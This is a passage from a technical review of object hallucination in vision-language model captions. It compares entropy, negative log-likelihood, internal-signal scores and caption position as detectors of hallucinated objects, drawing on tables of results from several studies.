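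Low confidence in any such chart might mostly reflect small size, since small objects may be both harder to identify and less predictable. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew boxes around five objects in an image and asked the model to name each one from a list of 50 classes. In their analysis of LLaVA-13B, they fixed the answer template so that the model chose only the object names. For each answer, they recorded the entropy at the name's first token, the object's size, its distance from the center of the image and the frequency of its class in COCO.

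Wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones. The size of the individual object had no statistical relationship with errors, so it can't account for the entropy gap in this experiment. Errors were related to the total area covered by all objects of the same class and to training frequency, with fewer errors on common classes. But the task differs from captioning. Something is always in the box, so a "hallucination" here is a wrong name for a real object. Wrong names also outnumbered right ones. On mixed sets of objects in images from outside the training data, LLaVA-13B named only 27% correctly.

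### How large is the gap?

The clearest figures for captions are in Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, a paper about a decoding method that reduces hallucination. They measured the entropy at each noun in LLaVA-1.5's captions of the AMBER images, before applying their method:

| Nouns | Average entropy | Number of nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 1.95 | 2,949 |
| Hallucinated objects | 3.27 | 589 |
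| Any noun after "The" | 2.00 | 4,858 |
| Any noun after "A" | 3.19 | 2,286 |
| All nouns | 2.31 | 16,397 |

The entropy gap between hallucinated and real objects is 1.32. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an entropy of 1.95 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 3.27 to choosing among about 26.

The gap between "A" and "The" is almost as large, at 1.19. This makes sense, because "The" often refers back to something the caption has already mentioned, while "A" usually introduces something new, which is harder to predict. Hallucinations are also more common after "A". Ha and colleagues counted 853 real and 248 hallucinated objects after "A", a hallucination rate of 23%, compared with 2,424 real and 150 hallucinated objects after "The", a rate of 6%.

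So some of the difference in entropy between real and hallucinated objects comes from the difference between old and new information. Of the objects that followed one of these two articles, 62% of the hallucinated ones came after "A", compared with 26% of the real ones. By a rough calculation, if entropy depended only on the article, that imbalance would produce a gap of about 0.43, a third of the observed 1.32. Doubt about the image is the obvious candidate to explain the rest.

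The figures for "A" also suggest that many real objects have high entropy. Nouns after "A" have nearly the same average entropy as hallucinated objects, even though the real objects among them outnumber the hallucinated ones by more than three to one. This isn't conclusive, because over half of the nouns after "A" are on neither AMBER's list of real objects nor its list of likely hallucinations, and these unlabeled nouns could be raising the average.

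Averages alone can't show how far the two groups overlap, but AUROC can. Chen and colleagues, whose first-mention rule avoids much of the problem with repeated nouns, report AUROCs for NLL and entropy of 81% to 83% on InstructBLIP-7B, 72% to 74% on the two LLaVA-1.5 models, and 64% to 69% on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. To translate these into overlap, suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

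| AUROC | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Overlap of the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| 82% (InstructBLIP) | 1.3 | 52% |
| 73% (LLaVA-1.5) | 0.9 | 67% |
| 66% (newer models) | 0.6 | 77% |

These are only approximations, because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. But they show that two groups can have clearly different averages and still mostly overlap. The gap also seems smaller in newer models, though this may be partly because CHAIR's labels are less accurate for them.

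Confidence also helps distinguish real objects from invented ones among those that another model has left out. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with versions trained further to reduce hallucination, which mention fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones. Lee took the objects that only the original model had mentioned and kept those whose first token had a high enough probability. The resulting captions had a lower hallucination rate than captions with objects picked at random from the same pool. For one retrained version, the cutoff was a log probability of −1.71, or a probability of 0.18. The cutoff had to be low enough to recover the real objects that retraining had removed, which suggests that a fair number of them had low probabilities.

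### Where the difference arises

Some recent studies have looked beyond the final probability of the object's token. A vision-language model processes each token through many layers, and researchers can read provisional probabilities from each one. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) tracks how much probability each layer gives to the model's final top 40 candidates, for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. Before a truthful token, probability concentrated on these candidates in earlier layers than before a hallucinated one, and its average across layers was higher. The difference is probably not just due to probability being split between synonyms like "couch" and "sofa", since a set of 40 can include both.

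Low confidence in a hallucinated object doesn't necessarily mean that the model was close to naming the correct one. *Revisit What You See* (2025) compares the probabilities of real and hallucinated objects at each position in a caption, with and without the image, keeping the preceding text the same. Over all 88,706 positions, the image raised the probability of real objects relative to hallucinated ones. At the 190 positions where the model wrote a hallucinated object, there was no significant shift. That sample is small, but the image apparently did little to favor real objects at those positions.

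The evidence on confidence in the words before a hallucinated object is contradictory. *TruthPrInt* (2025) takes the lowest confidence among the words that precede each object in its sentence, and concludes that low-confidence words often precede hallucinations. But the averages it reports are higher before hallucinated objects than before real ones (0.39 versus 0.31 for MiniGPT-4, 0.29 versus 0.22 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.29 versus 0.20 for mPLUG-Owl2). The two columns may have been swapped. The measure also depends on where the object appears, because an object near the end of a sentence has more words before it, any of which could have low confidence. Until someone repeats the measurement and controls for the object's position, the case for lower confidence rests on the object's own token.

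## How well do confidence and entropy separate hallucinated objects from real ones?

NLL and entropy detect hallucinated objects clearly better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on. Across six models, Chen and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 70.3% for NLL and 71.9% for entropy, where guessing gives 50%. Other groups report values from 46% to 73%, sometimes for the same model. Scores taken from inside the model usually do better.

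### The main test

Chen and colleagues had six open models describe the same 5,000 photographs, drawn at random from COCO's 2014 validation set, using the prompt "Describe this image in detail" and greedy decoding. They scored each object by the first token of its first mention and used CHAIR to label it as real or hallucinated, excluding the word "orange". They then repeated the test on two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. All figures are percentages, and a detector that guesses at random would have an AUPRC equal to the hallucination rate.

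| Model | Hallucination rate | NLL AUROC | Entropy AUROC | NLL AUPRC | Entropy AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
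| **Average of the six** | 21.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 41.0 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.3 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15.0 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Entropy had a higher AUROC than NLL on all eight models, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, so considering the alternatives to the written token seems to help a little. It helped most on Qwen3.5-9B, where entropy's AUPRC was 5.5 points higher.

Both scores have an AUPRC about twice that of random guessing. For entropy, the ratio ranges from 1.7 on InternVL2-8B to 2.4 on InstructBLIP-7B. The scores worked slightly better on Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B than on the older Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, so they aren't becoming steadily less useful with each release, at least in these two families.

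The results hardly changed when Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the most obvious objects first, then smaller background details. The averages were 70.8% for NLL and 72.3% for entropy. The LLaVA-1.5-7B row is identical to the original in every column, which could be a copying error, but results for the other five models were also stable. Sampling at a temperature of 1, with three random seeds, also did not change the overall pattern.

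### How much depends on the labels?

CHAIR's labeling mistakes are a concern, especially for recent models. Chen and colleagues gave each caption and its list of object words to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked which words referred to objects in the image. This filter removed cases like "phone" in "phone number", and it cut 10–15% of all objects for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The detectors' relative performance stayed much the same. But Claude received only the text, so the filter couldn't correct labels for objects that are in the photograph but missing from the annotations.

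A short calculation shows what such errors could do. Suppose that a share $a$ of the objects labeled as hallucinated are really there, and that their scores look like those of any other real object. The detector can only guess at these, so if its true AUROC is $A$, the measured one is

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-a)\,A + a \cdot 0.5$$

If half of the objects labeled as hallucinated were actually real, a true AUROC of 80% would be measured as 65%. Confidence and entropy could therefore be better detectors than the modest figures for recent models indicate.

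The audit by Wang and Lai suggests that for recent models, some of the measured success may come from detecting doubtful objects, whether or not they are there. Excluding the label "orange", they examined 360 labels for Qwen3-VL-8B, and at least one of the two checks found the object absent in only 99 cases. If the other 261 objects scored like ordinary real ones, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 64%. Entropy reached 68.5% on this model. Unless the captions in the two studies were very different, many of the mislabeled objects must have had higher entropy than ordinary real objects. That is plausible, because borderline and unannotated objects are often hard to make out.

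Chen and colleagues also ran the test on 5,000 images from Objects365, a collection annotated with 365 classes of object instead of COCO's 80. Both scores did worse:

| Model | NLL AUROC | Entropy AUROC | Entropy AUPRC | Guessing AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.1 | 73.8 | 59.2 | 34.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.8 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 39.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.0 | 69.4 | 55.5 | 36.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.7 | 58.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
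| Gemma-4-E4B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.0 | 56.7 | 50.8 | 43.7 |
| **Average** | 63.9 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 38.8 |

The average AUPRC is higher than on COCO only because the hallucination rate is higher. On the three newer models, the scores are not far above guessing.

Some of this drop probably also comes from the labels. Objects365 has no human captions, so CHAIR can't use them to catch objects the annotators missed. Having more classes also makes it more likely that a word will be matched to the wrong class. Still, nobody has audited these labels as Wang and Lai did for COCO, so the scores may simply work less well on a wider range of objects.

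### Why other studies report different numbers

Most papers that propose a new detector include NLL and entropy as baselines. One of them is by Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, who tested eight models on 500 COCO images. This table compares AUROCs on COCO captions from four studies, with NLL first and entropy second:

| Model | Chen and colleagues | Park and Li | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
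|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.4 / 73.4 | 63.7 / 64.0 | 70.3 / 71.4 | 71.5 / 72.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 72.2 / 73.6 | 63.1 / 63.2 | 69.1 / 71.0 | – |
| InstructBLIP | 81.1 / 82.5 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 65.3 / 65.8 | – |
| Shikra | – | 60.4 / 62.9 | 66.7 / 69.2 | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | – | 59.4 / 60.6 | 57.6 / 45.8 | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | – | 56.1 / 57.5 | 59.0 / 58.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 59.1 / 59.1 | 65.5 / 68.1 | 63.6 / 65.4 |
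| InternVL3-8B | – | 55.7 / 55.5 | 64.3 / 64.4 | – |

Three of the four groups put LLaVA-1.5-7B between 70% and 73%, so that range seems fairly reliable. Park and Li's figure is about nine points lower than Chen and colleagues', which is hard to explain because both groups used 5,000 COCO validation images, the same prompt, greedy decoding, the same length limit, and the first token of an object's first mention. Chance might account for about one point with 5,000 images, or about three with 500.

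The labels did differ somewhat. Park and Li count 14,910 real and 4,121 hallucinated objects for this model, a hallucination rate of 21.7%, compared with 25.1% in the other study. But the two studies report nearly the same scores for Park and Li's own detector, GLSim (83.7% and 83.5%). If the labels were the main problem, GLSim's results should have differed as well. The discrepancy more likely comes from how each group computed the baselines, for example from which position it read the probabilities. Both groups have released their code, so running both versions on the same captions could settle this.

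Baseline scores can be unreliable in other papers too. Wen and colleagues report an AUROC of 52.9% for GLSim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, more than 30 points below the figure in the original GLSim paper. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its competitors, so a large lead over NLL in a single paper is weak evidence until another group reproduces it.

For InstructBLIP, the outlier is the high figure from Chen and colleagues, since two other groups found about 65%. This disagreement matters because confidence seems to work less well on newer models mainly when InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are compared with the rest. The results from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues show no clear trend with model age. Entropy does better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B than on InstructBLIP, and it does worst on MiniGPT-4, one of the oldest models.

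Zhou and colleagues first charted the difference in NLL between real and hallucinated objects on MiniGPT-4, but later tests on that model found only weak separation. Entropy had an AUROC of 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues asked the models to "Describe the given image in detail", and Lai and colleagues used "Please describe the image in detail". Such small differences in wording probably matter little, because the scores were stable when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt more substantially.

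AUPRC needs more care to compare across studies because it depends on which class is treated as positive. For entropy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li report an AUPRC of 85.0% with real objects as the positive class. Since 78.3% of the objects in their captions were real, guessing would score 78.3%, and entropy added only 6.7 points. Chen and colleagues report 46.4% for the same model with hallucinated objects as the positive class, which is 21.3 points above their guessing level of 25.1%. AUROC stays the same when the positive class is switched, as long as the direction of the score is reversed too.

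In Park and Li's results for MiniGPT-4, NLL has an AUPRC of 81.2%, below the 83.6% expected from guessing, even though its AUROC is above 50%. This suggests that hallucinations were overrepresented among the objects the model was most confident about.

Accuracy, the share of objects that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative. Wen and colleagues report accuracies between 87.1% and 87.4% for six existing detectors on InternVL-2.5-4B's captions, although the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 61.5% to 82.5%. When few objects are hallucinated, a detector can reach high accuracy by flagging almost nothing.

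Some papers also test the same scores on yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Entropy does better on these questions than on captions. Wen and colleagues measured an AUROC between 80.8% and 83.2% for entropy on POPE, a benchmark of such questions. Those figures don't carry over to captions, where entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the object.

There are fewer results for maximum softmax probability, margin and energy. Song and colleagues compared all three with entropy on 1,000 COCO images, but reported the results only as curves. Their strongest baseline, an attention-based score, had AUROCs of 74.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 74.7% on the 13B version, so all four output-based scores were below that. This is consistent with the 73% to 74% that Chen and colleagues measured for entropy. Petryk and colleagues also found a weak result for energy, so there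 is no reason to expect much improvement from switching to another formula.

### Does model size matter?

All these tests used open models with roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Chen and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from testing larger models, and that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates.

The only clean comparison of model sizes is between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. Three groups each found that entropy's AUROC differed by less than a point between the two. But that is a narrow range of sizes, and both models date from 2023. A much larger model might recognize most of the objects that smaller ones are unsure about. Its remaining hallucinations could then be harder cases, and these results don't show whether it would write them with more confidence or less.

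### How far ahead are scores from inside the model?

Output-based scores use only the final probabilities. Internal-signal scores also use the model's hidden representations (the lists of numbers that it computes for each token and image patch at every layer) or its attention weights. Chen and colleagues tested five of them:

- Internal confidence is the highest probability that any image patch, at any layer, gives to the object's name when its representation is converted into token probabilities.
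- Contextual lens is the greatest similarity between the representation of the object word and that of any image patch.
- GLSim combines the word's similarity to the most relevant image patches with its similarity to the last token of the prompt, which carries a summary of the whole scene.
- SVAR (summed visual attention ratio) adds up the attention from the object's token to the image. Less attention means more suspicion.
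- PAS (prelim attention score) adds up the attention from the object's token to the earlier words of the caption. More attention means more suspicion.

These are the averages over the six models of the main test:

| Score | COCO AUROC | COCO AUPRC | Objects365 AUROC | Objects365 AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 70.3 | 41.0 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| Entropy | 71.9 | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.1 |
| Contextual lens | 73.2 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 51.1 |
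| Internal confidence | 76.2 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 56.6 |
| GLSim | 79.5 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| PAS | 81.2 | 48.7 | 68.6 | 56.1 |
| SVAR | 81.3 | 50.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 |

SVAR and PAS score more than nine AUROC points higher than entropy on COCO, and they beat it on all eight models, including the two newer ones. On Objects365, the lead is four to six points.

The other three are less dependable. GLSim has an AUROC of 80.2% on Gemma-4-E4B but only 64.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B, where entropy has 68.5%. Contextual lens falls to 53.9% on Gemma-4-E4B, barely better than guessing, and internal confidence is six points behind entropy on InternVL3.5-8B. An internal-signal score chosen for a new model without testing could easily do worse than entropy.

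Part of the lead also comes from tuning. GLSim, SVAR, PAS and contextual lens all require choosing layers, and GLSim has further settings. For models that the original papers didn't cover, Chen and colleagues chose the layers and settings by testing them on 500 labeled training images. NLL and entropy have no settings to tune, so they work without labeled images.

A position baseline, which ignores the image, does about as well on COCO as the best of these scores, so it is also unclear how much of the lead comes from better evidence about the photograph.

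### What an AUROC of 66.5% means in practice

Suppose that a user wants warnings about objects in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B. With the hallucination rate that Chen and colleagues measured, 208 of every 1,000 objects would be hallucinated and 792 real. NLL has an AUROC of 66.5% on this model. To turn that into a number of warnings, assume again that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

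$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.665) \approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve.

If the user accepts false alarms on 10% of the real objects, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations above their average. That is only 0.68 above the average of the hallucinated objects, and about 25% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The detector would therefore catch about 52 of the 208 hallucinated objects, miss 156, and raise 79 false alarms. Other thresholds give a different balance:

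| Share of real objects flagged | Hallucinated objects caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 40 | 44% |
| 10% | 52 | 79 | 40% |
| 30% | 110 | 238 | 32% |
| 75% | 187 | 595 | 24% |

At every threshold in the table, most flagged objects are real. Catching 90% of the hallucinated objects would also flag three quarters of the real ones. The bell curves are a simplification, but they imply an AUPRC of about 34%, close to the 35.7% that Chen and colleagues measured, so the table's numbers are probably close too.

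By the same calculation, a detector using SVAR, which has an AUROC of 79.3% on this model, would give 94 correct warnings instead of 52, with the same 79 false alarms. On InstructBLIP-7B, where entropy has an AUROC of 82.5% and the hallucination rate is higher, a detector using entropy would catch 135 of 262 hallucinated objects with 74 false alarms.

NLL is more useful for deciding what to check first. A person with time to check 131 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,000 objects would find about 27 hallucinated ones by choosing at random, and about 52 by starting with the highest NLL.

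## Why do hallucinated objects appear late in captions, and does position predict them better than confidence?

Hallucinated objects tend to come later in a caption than real ones. On COCO photographs, an object's position predicts hallucination better than NLL or entropy does. This is most likely because models name large, obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones last. Earlier errors and a growing reliance on the text they have already generated probably also contribute.

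### How much later they appear

Zhou and colleagues measured where an object appears with a position score:

$$\text{PoScore}(o) = \frac{\text{Index}(o)}{N}$$

Here $\text{Index}(o)$ is the position of the object's token in the caption and $N$ is the caption's length. If every word is one token in the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", then "woman" scores 2/12, or 0.17, "cell phone" scores 0.50 and the hallucinated bench scores 1.

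In MiniGPT-4's hand-labeled captions of 200 COCO images, hallucinated objects clustered towards the end. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with 5,000 COCO images, with images from ImageNet and Conceptual Captions, and even in the short captions of older models such as OFA and BLIP-2.

They also published figures that allow a rough comparison with confidence. In six models, between 23% and 44% of the objects in the later part of a caption were hallucinated, compared with 10% to 23% of the objects with above-average NLL. The share was higher for late objects in every model. The two cutoffs may select different numbers of objects, so the comparison isn't fair, but it was an early hint that position might predict hallucination better than confidence does.

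Later studies confirmed the pattern in more models. *IKOD* (2025), a paper about a decoding method, reports that hallucinated mentions came later than real ones in eight models, by 4.8% to 21.8% of the caption's length. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in all six models of their main test. It was much clearer in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which share the language model Vicuna, than in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. On the Objects365 images, hallucinated objects did not reliably come later in the captions of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B.

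Labeling errors could exaggerate the tendency of hallucinated objects to appear late. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) argues that CHAIR's errors overstate hallucination most in detailed captions. If those errors occur mostly near the end of captions, CHAIR will wrongly flag more late objects than early ones. Labeling errors can't fully explain the pattern, because Zhou and colleagues also found it with hand-made labels.

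The strongest evidence against a steady rise comes from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* They divided the sentences of each caption into four quarters and compared them with a detailed human description of the same image. The human description could support a sentence, contradict it, or do neither, as with a vague remark about the mood or a correct detail that the human writer had skipped. In all six models they tested, contradictions were most common in the middle of the caption. In three of the six, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last quarter had slightly fewer contradictions than the first. These are the averages, with sentences weighted by the kind of claim they make:

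| Sentences | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| Contradicted | 37.0% | 38.6% |
| Neither | 10.3% | 28.1% |

The contradicted share averaged about 47% in the two middle quarters. Many captions therefore become more general toward the end, rather than steadily more false.

Part of the apparent conflict with the other studies comes from what each one counts. Hu and colleagues count sentences, including claims about colors and relations, whereas the position studies count objects. A closing remark about a calm atmosphere, for example, adds a sentence but no object. Without the sentences in the "neither" row, the contradicted share rises from 41% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, so a checkable claim is more likely to be wrong near the end of a caption.

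### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues turned the pattern into a detector, the position baseline. An object's score is the token position where its first mention begins, counted from the start of the caption. A second version divides this position by the caption's length. Neither version uses the photograph, the model's probabilities or the meaning of the words.

The table compares both versions with entropy on the COCO images from the main test. All figures are percentages. NLL had a lower AUROC than entropy on every model.

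| Model | Entropy AUROC | Position AUROC | Position ÷ length AUROC | Entropy AUPRC | Position AUPRC | Position ÷ length AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.4 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.6 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 39.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.8 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 31.2 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
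| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 29.7 |
| **Average of the six** | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 33.7 |

An object's position in the caption predicts hallucination better than entropy does on all eight models, with an AUROC 5 to 11 points higher. On both LLaVA-1.5 models, position divided by caption length also outperforms all five internal-signal scores that Chen and colleagues tested.

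Position does less well when measured by AUPRC. Entropy beats plain position on Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and InternVL3.5-8B, and ties with length-adjusted position on Gemma. AUPRC depends heavily on the top of the ranking, which plain position fills with the last objects of the longest captions, whether or not they are real. Dividing position by caption length helps because it accounts for token 80 being near the end of a 90-token caption but early in a 300-token one. However, the adjusted score can't be calculated until the model has finished the caption.

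Position predicts hallucinated objects less well on newer models. Its average AUROC is 85.0% on InstructBLIP and the two LLaVA-1.5 models, and 74.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. But it did better on Qwen3.5-9B than on the older Qwen3-VL-8B, so it doesn't get worse with every release.

Position's performance drops more when the images change. On Objects365, its average AUROC was 66.0%, only 1.6 points above entropy's, and its AUPRC of 52.5% was slightly below entropy's 53.1%. On Gemma's captions of these images, both NLL and entropy had a higher AUROC than position. Because position loses most of its lead on new images, it probably reflects a captioning habit that happens to correlate with hallucination. How far it can be trusted depends on what causes that habit.

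### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhou and colleagues suggested that hallucinated objects appear late because errors accumulate. The model stays close to the image at first, but once it writes something false, that text becomes part of the input for every later token and can lead to more errors. For example, a model that has invented a dining table might go on to mention plates and a vase. Zhou and colleagues supported their other two factors (co-occurring objects and uncertainty) with theorems, but for position they only cited work on error accumulation in time series.

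More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* They eliminated hallucinated objects from a caption's second sentence and let the model continue. Compared with ordinary greedy decoding, the later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones. Doing the same with the third sentence had a similar effect. Since they changed the early text and watched what followed, this is good evidence that one hallucination can lead to another. (A different second sentence may also have steered the caption towards easier subjects.)

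However, error accumulation can't explain the first hallucination in a caption or why it tends to come late. It also doesn't easily explain hallucinations in the short captions from OFA and BLIP-2, which leave little room for errors to build up.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself causes hallucinations. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area and annotated it again. In another, they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, and adding more description made them appear earlier still.

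The added sentences described real objects, so they contained no errors that could accumulate. Zheng and colleagues think the model tends to give complete answers without repetition, so once it has mentioned everything it can recognize, it adds things that would suit the scene. Cropping leaves fewer objects to recognize, and a description in the prompt already mentions some of them, so in both cases the model runs out of new objects to describe sooner.

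They also gave each image five different prompts. On average, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses. If hallucinations came mainly from captions drifting off course, they should have varied more between prompts, because the preceding text was different each time. The repetition suggests that something in the image or the type of scene repeatedly leads to the same wrong guess.

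### Does the model rely more on its own text?

A second explanation is that the image has less influence as the caption grows, because the text gets longer while the image stays the same size. *CRoPS* (2026) tracks how much a model's output depends on the image during generation, and finds that this dependence shrinks until later tokens depend mainly on the text. The figures in *IKOD* are consistent with this, since hallucinated mentions cluster where the model's attention to the image is low.

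Attention alone is weak evidence, though. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so the image's share tends to fall as text accumulates, for both real and hallucinated objects. In *IKOD*, average attention to the image was 0.1% to 9.7% lower for hallucinated mentions, a tiny difference in some models.

Tests that change the input are more convincing. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts tokens by how much the image affects their probability. Hallucinations were more frequent in and around tokens that the image barely affected, and they were often objects that commonly appear together. *Watch Closely* (2025) describes a simpler test in which changing the opening phrase from "In this picture," to "On the road," considerably shifted the model's probabilities for the same photograph.

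If text takes over from the image, confidence should become a poorer guide in long captions. A model may be sure of a word because it suits the previous six sentences. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, tested this with very detailed captions by LLaVA-NeXT. GPT-4 picked out objects that might be hallucinations, and people checked each one against the image. Lee and colleagues then compared four detectors:

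| Detector | How it scores an object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | NLL of the whole name | 57.5% |
| Object detector | A separate program looks for the object | 61.5% |
| Consistency | How rarely it appears in 40 sampled captions | 73.5% |
| Isolation | NLL of "Yes" when the model is asked if the object is in the photo | 81.4% |

Confidence was not much better than guessing at detecting hallucinated objects. When the threshold was set for a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 95.1%, about what random scores would give. After the 192nd token, neither confidence nor consistency distinguished hallucinated objects from real ones at all.

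Lee and colleagues made the test hard by including only objects that GPT-4 had flagged as suspicious. But two studies without this selection, by Park and Li and by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, measured AUROCs of only 56.1% and 59.0% for NLL on LLaVA-NeXT-7B's captions of COCO images, so the selection is probably not the only reason for Lee and colleagues' low figure.

Given the same photograph, the same model judged the objects much better when asked about them in isolation, without the caption. This fits the idea that the caption's text interferes with its judgment, but doesn't prove it, because a yes-or-no question also removes the uncertainty about wording that affects NLL in captions of any length.

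### What happens when the earlier sentences are gone

Chen and colleagues tested how the preceding text affects each detection score. They took objects from the fifth sentence or later, deleted every sentence before the one containing the object, and recomputed the score with the same photograph and object word. But deletion both moves the object to an earlier position and removes the information in the deleted sentences.

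To separate the two, they also tried replacing the earlier sentences instead of deleting them. The replacements were neutral lines of similar length that would suit any photograph, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the information and leaves the object roughly where it was. The part of the change that is due to position is then

$$\text{position's share} = \frac{\text{change after removal} - \text{change after replacement}}{\text{change after removal}}$$

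Suppose a caption spends four sentences on a table laid for dinner and then mentions a knife, and the model gives "knife" a probability of 0.60. Deleting the four sentences lowers the probability to 0.20, while replacing them with neutral sentences lowers it to 0.33. The corresponding NLLs are 0.51, 1.61 and 1.11, so deletion raises the NLL by 1.10 and replacement raises it by 0.60. The difference of 0.50 is position's share, about 46% of the rise from deletion.

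Those probabilities are made up, but Chen and colleagues also found 46% for NLL on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing the earlier sentences raised NLL, so objects looked *more* likely to be hallucinated when they moved towards the start. Entropy responded more to the lost information than to the change in position.

The attention-based scores, SVAR and PAS, shifted in the opposite direction, making objects look much less suspicious after removal. Position accounted for 93% of the fall for SVAR and 98% for PAS. The share was 67% for GLSim and 20% for contextual lens, which both compare internal representations of the word and the image. The direct dependence on position was weaker in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, though SVAR and PAS still showed it.

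So a large part of what SVAR and PAS detect in LLaVA-1.5's captions is that the object comes late. Position doesn't help NLL in this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that it rises because it measures how well a word fits the text before it, which is what language models learn to predict in training. After four sentences about dinner, "knife" is easy to predict, but without them it is less predictable, even if a knife is clearly visible in the image.

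The 46% deserves some caution because the neutral sentences still indicate that a description is already under way. "In addition to the table" is an odd way to open a description, which could raise NLL regardless of position. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement sentences still carry some information.

An object's NLL tends to be lower when more text precedes it, while the risk of hallucination tends to be higher late in the caption. A detector that uses a fixed NLL threshold could therefore be too lenient where hallucinations are most common.

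### Obvious objects first, small ones last

The third explanation is the order in which models describe things. A model describing a street will probably start with the bus and the people, and only later get to whatever is on the far pavement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later objects are smaller and harder to recognize, so the model gets more of them wrong. On this account, the difficulty of the objects causes the hallucinations, rather than their late position in the caption.

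*Watch Closely* reports that the part of the model that processes the image is less sensitive to objects that cover a small area, and that an object's logit (the raw number behind its probability) grows with its share of the picture. This would make small objects more difficult for the model, but the evidence on size is mixed. When Chen, Ma and colleagues had LLaVA-13B name objects inside marked boxes, an individual object's size had no statistical relationship with errors. However, the boxes showed the model where to look, and finding a small object may be much of the difficulty.

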